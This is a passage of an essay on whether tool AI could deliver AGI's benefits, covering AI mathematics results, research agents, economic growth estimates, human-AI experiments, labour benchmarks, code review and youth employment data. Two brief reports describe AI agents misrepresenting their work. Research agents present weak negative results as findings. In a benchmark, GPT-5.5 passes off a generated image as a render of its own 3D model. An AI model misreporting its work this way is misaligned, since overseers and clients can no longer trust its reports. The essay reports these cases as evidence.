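The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark built from them. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems, chose 68 that he considered both difficult and significant. AI agents had to write their solutions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

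Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved five of the 68. This cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, because most of the money went on failures. Epoch AI described such breakthroughs as "real but still fairly uncommon". They soon became more common, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

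People chose the Erdős problems, checked that the Lean versions matched the originals and built the software around the models. During an attempt, the agent worked without human help. It could run code, search a library of 476,000 papers and hand parts of the job to other agents.

The extent of human direction is less clear in OpenAI's release. On 6 October the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. A person edited at least one of the papers for readability. Some of the questions are so specialised that several mathematicians suspect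 the model came up with them itself. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The model's success rate can't be reliably estimated by dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives about 9 per cent. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and some of those may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

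About 42 per cent of the main results come with a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the 722 manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It withdrew them because of a sign error, and it revised 14 other papers (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*).

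Mathematicians still have to check that a valid Lean proof proves what the accompanying paper claims. In September OpenAI announced that the same model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, though Hansen believes the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI has not released its 1,147-page proof of another claim, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, so outside mathematicians can't check it.

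The Navier–Stokes proof also led to a dispute over credit. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether scientists can safely use an AI company's products for unpublished work. This matters to the case for tool AI too, since scientists may not use a tool for their best ideas if they don't trust its supplier.

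Even allowing for errors and disputes, these results count against the claim that little would be lost without autonomous researchers, but only if a world of tool AI would have to give up such results. It is not obvious that it would. Aguirre would allow "smart and general passive 'oracles'", and a mathematician who asks a question and receives a proof might be said to consult one. But Astra is a general model, and in Epoch AI's tests it worked alone for many hours on problems that had defeated experts, so it came close to combining all three properties that Aguirre wants to keep apart.

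In those tests, Astra's surroundings limited what it could do. It worked in a sealed environment without network access and could output only a proof for a computer to check. A rule about how people may use AI could permit that arrangement, while a rule about which models companies may build might forbid it. Supporters of tool AI who want to keep these mathematical results would have to accept the first kind of rule, and also accept that somebody could use the same models elsewhere with fewer limits.

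### Research without an answer key

In most sciences, researchers can't state their questions in Lean, and no program can check whether their work is finished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents under these conditions. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

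The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring two and one out of six overall. The agents proposed approaches much like the original authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues also had the agents send their drafts to AI reviewers. These reviewers never recommended acceptance through dozens of rounds of revision, and they raised many of the objections that human reviewers made later. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A competent scientist who read the same criticism might have told them to collect better data or start again. This suggests that a person directing such agents could get much more out of them, although the study did not test this.

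Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the submissions, which may have made them harsher. Six days is also a short time for questions that took the original researchers months, though the agents did not use all of it. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models.

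Agents currently do best when they have a fixed question and a reliable way to check the answer. In Sytsma's simulations, most of the benefit comes only once agents dominate research. If that is right, agents that still need a scientist to tell them when to change course would not deliver it. This favours tools for now, but it depends on the limits of mid-2026 models, which could change quickly.

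### How much of AI's value comes from research

Premise 1, that tool AI would yield most of the gains, could be false even if scientists with tools could discover everything that AGI would. Research may account for only a small part of AGI's value. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argue this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*.

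Erdil and Barnett start from the growth of American labour productivity, which averaged 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to research and development (R&D) by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research, which brings the contribution of R&D to about a fifth of the growth. Additional capital explains about half, and better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge contribute much of the rest.

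A fifth is probably too low, because better technology is one of the reasons why firms buy more capital. In a standard growth model in which workers receive 60 per cent of income, a rise of 0.4 points in total factor productivity eventually raises output per worker by

0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67 points

That would be 35 per cent of the growth rather than 20. Research would still explain less than half.

Erdil and Barnett then compare what the economy would gain from more research with what it would gain from more labour of every kind. Increasing labour by 1 per cent raises output by about 0.6 per cent, and they estimate that this is around five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in research. The difference is large when AI multiplies either of them:

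| What AI doubles | Assumed effect of a 1% increase | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.12% | 9% |
| Research, if it causes all growth in total factor productivity | 0.3% | 23% |
| All labour | 0.6% | 52% |

A plan that kept the research tools but gave up broad automation would therefore keep the smaller part of the economic gain, even on the assumption most favourable to research. Erdil and Barnett grant that a technology that fully automated R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, even if people used it for nothing else. Advocates of tool AI can't claim that figure, because it assumes that AI can do research without humans.

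Automating research without automating most other jobs would also be difficult. Erdil and Barnett reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, such as preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and writing grant applications. They judged that only six need nothing but abstract reasoning, and only one of those is among the five most important. An AI system that could do the whole job would have to operate equipment, coordinate with colleagues and manage long projects. By then, they argue, AI could do most other jobs too. If they are right, a society that wanted autonomous scientists but not autonomous accountants would have to restrict how people used the technology, because it could already do both jobs.

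Giving up broad automation could also slow science. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to speed up research mainly by automating other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. In the ten-year example, people would still have to build the laboratories and run the trials, so a plan that speeds up only the scientists' work would not shorten those stages.

The argument most weakens a case for tool AI that relies on cures and discoveries to make up for forgone automation. It is less damaging to tool AI as Aguirre defines it, because his tools would also take over many tasks in offices and factories.

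Output is also a poor measure of what a cure is worth. If a pill that costs $10 saves a patient's life, national income may rise by little more than $10, although the patient would have paid far more. Judging medical research by its share of economic growth could therefore greatly understate how much it matters to people's welfare. It could understate both the benefit of cures that scientists find with tools and the loss from cures that they would find much later, or not at all, without AGI.

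## Experiments on people with AI, and on AI working alone

Growth models assume a value for how productive AI is when a person stays in charge, but researchers can measure it one task at a time by scoring a person alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. Subtracting the person's score from the joint score gives what the AI adds, and subtracting the AI's score from the joint score gives what the person adds. Defenders of premise 2, that tools complement workers, usually cite what the AI adds, but a firm deciding whether to keep the person cares about what the person adds. Few studies measure both.

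### What AI adds to a person

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant read each chat with a customer and suggested replies, which the worker could ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour than colleagues who did not have it yet.

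The assistant helped novices most. An earlier version of the paper reported a gain of 34 per cent for new and less skilled workers, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who did not. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best workers, so its suggestions mostly gave novices knowledge that experienced workers already had.

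AI that helps novices more than veterans lowers the price of expertise. Suppose a veteran resolves three problems an hour and a novice two, which makes the veteran worth 50 per cent more to the employer. If AI raises the novice's rate by 34 per cent and leaves the veteran's unchanged, the veteran's lead shrinks to 12 per cent. The veterans also supplied the knowledge that the AI passes on to novices, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether firms should pay workers for such data.

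By contrast, AI slowed experienced programmers down in a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use it, yet afterwards they believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) recounts that they accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up the code. The models missed things that the programmers knew about their projects but had never written down.

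METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the original trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR suspected that the true gain was larger, because many programmers who no longer wanted to work without AI had refused to take part or held back some of their tasks. The slowdown in the original trial is therefore evidence about the tools of early 2025, but the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed remains a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate how much AI has helped them.

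Novices don't always gain most from AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where adopting AI raised output by 27 per cent among ordinary engineers, 42 per cent among senior engineers and 39 per cent among the staff engineers above them, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. A likely reason is that the support assistant supplied knowledge that novices lacked, whereas a coding tool produces work that somebody has to judge. Experienced programmers are better at judging it, so the tool can keep their expertise valuable.

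### What a person adds to AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved on both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

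Two of the experiments and a later one on doctors illustrate the range:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | AI adds to person | Person adds to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |
| Diagnosing written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% | +2 | −16 |

People who were good at classifying birds could tell when to trust the AI and when to overrule it. People who were poor at spotting fake reviews could not, and sometimes overruled the AI when it was right.

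The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, where a person and an AI system answer the same question and someone has to choose between the answers. On creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either did alone. Creative work may suit collaboration because people can divide it up, for example by choosing the idea and leaving the draft to AI. However, only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative tasks, and the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. All the experiments predate the current models.

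A larger experiment on creative work supports the idea that AI helps workers, but it also shows that their colleagues might lose out. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports on 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble who developed product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. A second person raised scores without AI but added almost nothing on average once AI was available. AI helped the individual worker by substituting for a colleague. The experiment had no group in which AI worked alone, so it didn't measure what the remaining person added.

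The most direct recent tests are in medicine. The table's results for doctors come from a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. In a 2025 trial by the same group, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but no better than GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve the collaboration by having the AI compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Accuracy rose from 75 per cent to 82 or 85 per cent, depending on who gave an opinion first, but was still no higher than the AI's score alone.

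These trials leave out much of a doctor's work, because somebody had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do with AI when nobody has done that work for them. They gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full descriptions identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used their usual methods at home. Those consulting the models often left out important details or misunderstood the replies. Either a doctor who knows what to ask or an AI system that asked better questions could close much of that gap.

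Chess shows how a person's contribution can shrink. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, attributed their success to a better method of working with the computers. For some years, enthusiasts cited such teams as a model for human work in general. But chess programs kept improving, and players had fewer errors to correct. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly every game now ends in a draw.

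Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so programs can learn from millions of games against themselves. They can't practice treating patients or designing buildings this way, so people may be able to improve on an AI's work in those fields for much longer. But if a person working with an AI does better than the AI alone today, that doesn't show the advantage will last, especially if the AI is improving faster than the person.

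### What AI can finish alone

Two benchmarks test whether AI can do paid work, and their results differ widely. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, such as product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

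About eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Most of its work still fell short of professional standards. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes often basic failures in the earlier tests, including amateurish drawings, truncated videos and a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

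OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compare the AI's output with a professional's, and the AI succeeds if they prefer its output or call a tie. The first top score was 47 per cent, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports 74 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026, and OpenAI reported about 85 per cent for GPT-5.5 in April. Later models have been compared mainly on a variant run by the firm Artificial Analysis. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) gives Opus 5's rating on that variant as 1,861, but the rating ranks models against each other and doesn't show how often they match a professional.

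| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mostly real freelance projects | Devised by experts |
| Typical output | Video, audio, design, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets |
| Average time for a professional | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| GPT-5.2's score | 2.5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5's score | 6.3% | About 85% |

The same models score well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index, so differences between models can't explain the gap. Brand and Burnham point to the index's longer projects and to AI's weakness with images and sound. Length probably matters less, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken freelancers longer. They could finish some long jobs in minutes but failed at quick ones, such as transcribing music. GDPval's tasks also come with unusually complete instructions, which Windfall Trust suspects may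 inflate AI's scores.

A score of 15.8 per cent doesn't mean that clients could save 15.8 per cent of their costs. The average project cost $633, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. Suppose a client tries the agent on every project and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If it is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, the average saving on freelancers is

0.158 × $633 ≈ $100

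The client could spend more than that on the agent, even before paying anyone to check its work. The economics would improve if most attempts cost much less than the limit, or if a freelancer could finish what the agent had begun. Neither benchmark tests this second case, in which a person works with AI.

Even perfect scores would not show that AI could do whole jobs, because every task comes with a clear request and the necessary files. The Remote Labor Index also excludes work that involves talking to clients. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI scores highly, people will spend less time producing things and more time delegating and checking.

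Epoch AI tested models under conditions closer to a job, using tasks from its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, on which six models had to meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard in a test that included their successors. A score of 65 per cent means the work met about two-thirds of the requirements. That may be useful to an employee who can supply the rest, but it is not enough to replace her.

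*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of simulated workplace tasks to compare an agent that worked alone and an agent that a user could guide. Guidance helped the agent complete the overall procedure but led to more errors in the individual steps. But the same AI model played both the agent and the user, so the result is little evidence of what a real person would contribute.

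### Review as the limit on output

In programming, AI already produces enough work to test whether people can keep up with it. Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague reviews before they are accepted. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

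The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, but they probably understate an effect that grows with experience.

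The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited access to the tools. Even there, adoption raised output by 44 per cent in newer parts of the code but by only about 12 per cent in parts from before 2022, and the smaller estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

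Reviewers could not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but that gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed the code. Among the "fleet operators", a group of contributors whose code gets far less human review, the rate was already only about 50 per cent before coding agents came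 into use, and it then dropped below 30 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and that projects approved these faster when they came from outsiders than when they came from core members. Reviewing AI-generated code can also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which such code needed 11.8 per cent more rounds.

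More code does not necessarily mean more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of software by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). The bottleneck formula from the drug example gives a rough idea of what this implies. If coding is 2.8 times as fast and releases rise 1.3-fold, then

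1 / (1 − s + s / 2.8) = 1.3

and s, the share of a release that consists of coding, is about 36 per cent. Infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent. Review is one candidate for the rest of the work, along with testing and deciding what to build. The flat downloads suggest a further limit that no reviewer can remove, which is how much new software people want.

### Needed, or in the way

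This evidence can be read as showing that AI complements human labour. AI makes code plentiful, so the time of people who can judge it becomes more valuable. The evidence could also mean that people limit output, so a firm that wants more will try to do without them. Both happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. Human reviewers looked at a smaller share of pull requests, but the total grew so much that the number they reviewed still rose roughly 2.4-fold. However, the company met most of the additional demand with automated review, and many of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

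The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how much a rule requiring human involvement would reduce output. If the company had kept human review at 89 per cent of pull requests, and people had done only as much reviewing as they actually did, the number of pull requests could have grown only about 2.4-fold, leaving it 24 per cent below the actual figure. Keeping written comments at 39 per cent would have limited growth to about 1.7-fold, leaving the number 46 per cent below the actual figure. Aguirre's requirement that people stay "deeply and centrally involved" is closer to this stricter rule. The loss in useful software would probably be smaller, since Demirer, Musolff and Yang find that much additional code never reaches a release.

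Firms decide whether to keep human reviewers based partly on what happens without them. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign that AI-written changes led to unusually many bug fixes, so the company had little reason to restore human review. However, these measures can miss security flaws, or code that becomes hard to maintain years later.

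### The cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a general theory on this problem. They compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of doing the task falls rapidly as compute and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verification falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and experience, and on how long the consequences of a mistake take to appear. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

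The two costs divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

AI spread first in chat, images and short code snippets, where a person can judge the result in seconds. Catalini and colleagues expect more work to enter the Runaway Risk Zone as agents take on longer projects. Output would grow, but much of it would seem correct without being correct.

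Firms might deploy such work anyway because others bear some of the damage. In the earlier example, each uncorrected failure costs $1,000, and an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time costs $21 per task with a reviewer and $51 without her. If the firm pays only $200 per failure and its customers pay the rest, its own cost is $17 with the reviewer and $11 without her. It therefore drops her, although the firm and its customers together would be better off if it kept her. Catalini and colleagues call this harm to others a "Trojan Horse" externality.

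They also argue that keeping people in charge undermines itself over time. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates junior jobs stops training its future reviewers. Experts also turn their knowledge into data that trains their replacements, as the best support workers did. Tool AI could face both problems. A narrow tool that does a junior lawyer's research leaves the senior lawyer in control, but the junior lawyer may then miss the experience needed to take over the senior role.

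The theory depends on verification remaining a human task. Firms could escape the constraint if AI could check AI, but Catalini and colleagues think such checks create false confidence because the two systems may share blind spots. The Remote Labor Index offers some support for their view. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. It then rated GPT-5.5 successful on 17.9 per cent of projects, while human judges rated it successful on 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 presented a picture from an image generator as a view of its own 3D model of a bathroom. A judge had to open the 3D model to catch this, and AI systems are still poor at operating the software needed to do so.

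But the automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and a separate AI critic helped the agents improve their work before submitting it. Mathematicians can already leave much of their proof checking to Lean. The cost of verification can therefore fall a lot in some fields, and better AI should lower it in others. Catalini and colleagues may be right that it will fall more slowly than the cost of doing the work, but they are making an assumption about future technology and have not measured this.

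If checking remains the bottleneck, autonomous agents add less to useful output than you would expect from their speed, which strengthens the case for tools. Liability rules, which Catalini and colleagues recommend, could then encourage firms to keep reviewers. In the example, a firm that had to pay for all the damage would keep the reviewer, but only until the agent became so reliable that she cost more than she saved.

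## What AI use and employment data show so far

Experiments can show that an AI assistant makes workers faster, but not whether their employers then hire more or fewer people. Evidence on hiring has to come from ordinary workplaces. AI companies publish data on how people use their systems, and economists have begun to look for effects on employment in payroll records.

### Automation and augmentation in conversations with Claude

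The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models. Anthropic has Claude sort anonymised conversations into five types, which it groups as automation or augmentation:

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, such as translating a document, with little further exchange | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes, such as a more casual email | Automation |
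| Task iteration | Works with Claude to refine something | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on her own work | Augmentation |

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the balance has moved back and forth. The figures up to November 2025 come from a January report by Anthropic (2026), and the February 2026 figure comes from PPC Land, a trade publication. Some conversations fit neither group.

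| Claude.ai conversations | Augmentation | Automation | Directive type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 53% | – | – |

Anthropic believes that the underlying trend is towards automation and that the August figures exaggerated its speed. The evidence for a trend is weak, since the automated share rose by only four percentage points between January and November 2025.

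Businesses often reach Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. Anthropic classed 77 per cent of this business use as automation in September 2025, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the automated share of API use had fallen sharply. By then, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, made up much of the API sample. It splits a job into many small requests that Anthropic labels separately, so the fall may not mean that businesses were keeping more people involved. PPC Land attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified.

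Data on consumer conversations also leave out much of the work that people now give to agents. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) compared how people produce the same things with different products. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in Claude's chat and office products took 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. People gave Claude Code more autonomy even when the model was the same. The near-even split on Claude.ai therefore probably understates how much work people delegate to Claude overall.

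### Why the label does not reveal the effect on a job

Labeling a conversation as augmentation or automation describes how one user worked with Claude, but not who would otherwise have done the work. If a shop owner refines an advertisement with Claude over 13 rounds, the conversation counts as augmentation, even though a freelance copywriter may have lost a commission. An accountant's single request to reformat a file counts as automation, though she may spend the time she saves with clients.

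In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users that Anthropic linked to their conversations, 27 per cent said that AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy, and 57 per cent said that it had made their own skills more valuable. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Only 10 per cent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 per cent. The survey covered regular Claude users who chose to answer, so it provides little evidence about the people whose services they stopped buying.

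When AI takes over part of a job, the effect on the worker depends on which part. Anthropic estimated what would remain of various occupations without the tasks people already use Claude for. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine work such as buying tickets and collecting payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. If Autor and Thompson are right about expertise, this would tend to lower travel agents' pay and raise property managers' pay.

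### Fewer openings for young workers

Several prominent studies combine measures of AI exposure or use with employment records and look for a correlation, according to Brookings, a research institution in Washington. The best known is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. It uses data from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, so newly founded firms don't affect the results.

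To measure exposure, they use ratings by GPT-4 of how far language models could automate the tasks in each occupation. They then divide occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups. It grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Relative to the less exposed jobs, employment in the exposed jobs therefore ended up at

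0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

or 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study headlined declines of 13 and 16 per cent, but those came from a different calculation that adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

The overall labour market shows no such break. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Experienced workers in exposed jobs did about as well as those in other jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

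Firms brought about the change by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. After 2022, the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. For example, if AI lets customer-support workers resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour and customers have no more problems than before, the firm needs 13 per cent fewer workers. If a fifth of them leave each year, the firm can shrink by that much within a year by leaving about two-thirds of the vacancies unfilled. A hiring freeze excludes novices, who gained most from the support assistant described earlier.

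The 19 per cent gap measures how far young workers' employment in more exposed jobs fell relative to their employment in other jobs, not the share of young workers who lost a job or failed to find one. Of every 1,000 workers aged 22 to 25 in the sample in November 2022, about 570 were in the two more exposed groups and 430 were in other jobs. By June 2026 those numbers were about 507 and 473, so the total had fallen by only 2 per cent. If some graduates took less exposed jobs instead of becoming programmers, they widened the gap both by lowering employment in exposed jobs and by raising it in the jobs used for comparison. Young workers still fell behind, since employment grew in every older age group.

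### Interest rates, education and remote work

Economic conditions also changed in 2022. American interest rates began to rise in March, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms were reversing a hiring boom. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers in the United States and Britain have found similar falls, beginning in 2022, in hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. Any part of the fall that came before ChatGPT must have another cause.

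Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several alternatives by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table gives the change in employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth:

| What the comparison holds constant | Difference in growth | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | Yes |
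| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | Yes |
| Amount of remote work | −15.2 points | Yes |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | Barely |
| All three | −8.0 points | No |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Construction, for example, is sensitive to interest rates but not very exposed to AI. The measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the harm higher rates did to office work. However, the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and leaving out computing occupations hardly changes it.

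Education is a more serious challenge, because accounting for it halves the estimate, and the result is harder to interpret. Language models are good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so a high share of graduates may be what makes an occupation easy to automate. In that case, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. But if graduates' prospects worsened for unrelated reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is the better one.

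In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue for remote work as an explanation of the fall in junior hiring. Language models can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, so a fall in hiring caused by one may look like an effect of the other. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, they find that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably once they account for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed this method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two studies define "junior" differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age, which might explain some of the disagreement.

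Remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation for young people's slower employment growth in jobs exposed to AI. Their employment has also grown more slowly in jobs that are fairly exposed but have to be done on site, such as those of bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. In office jobs, it may be impossible to separate the effects of remote work and AI, because firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

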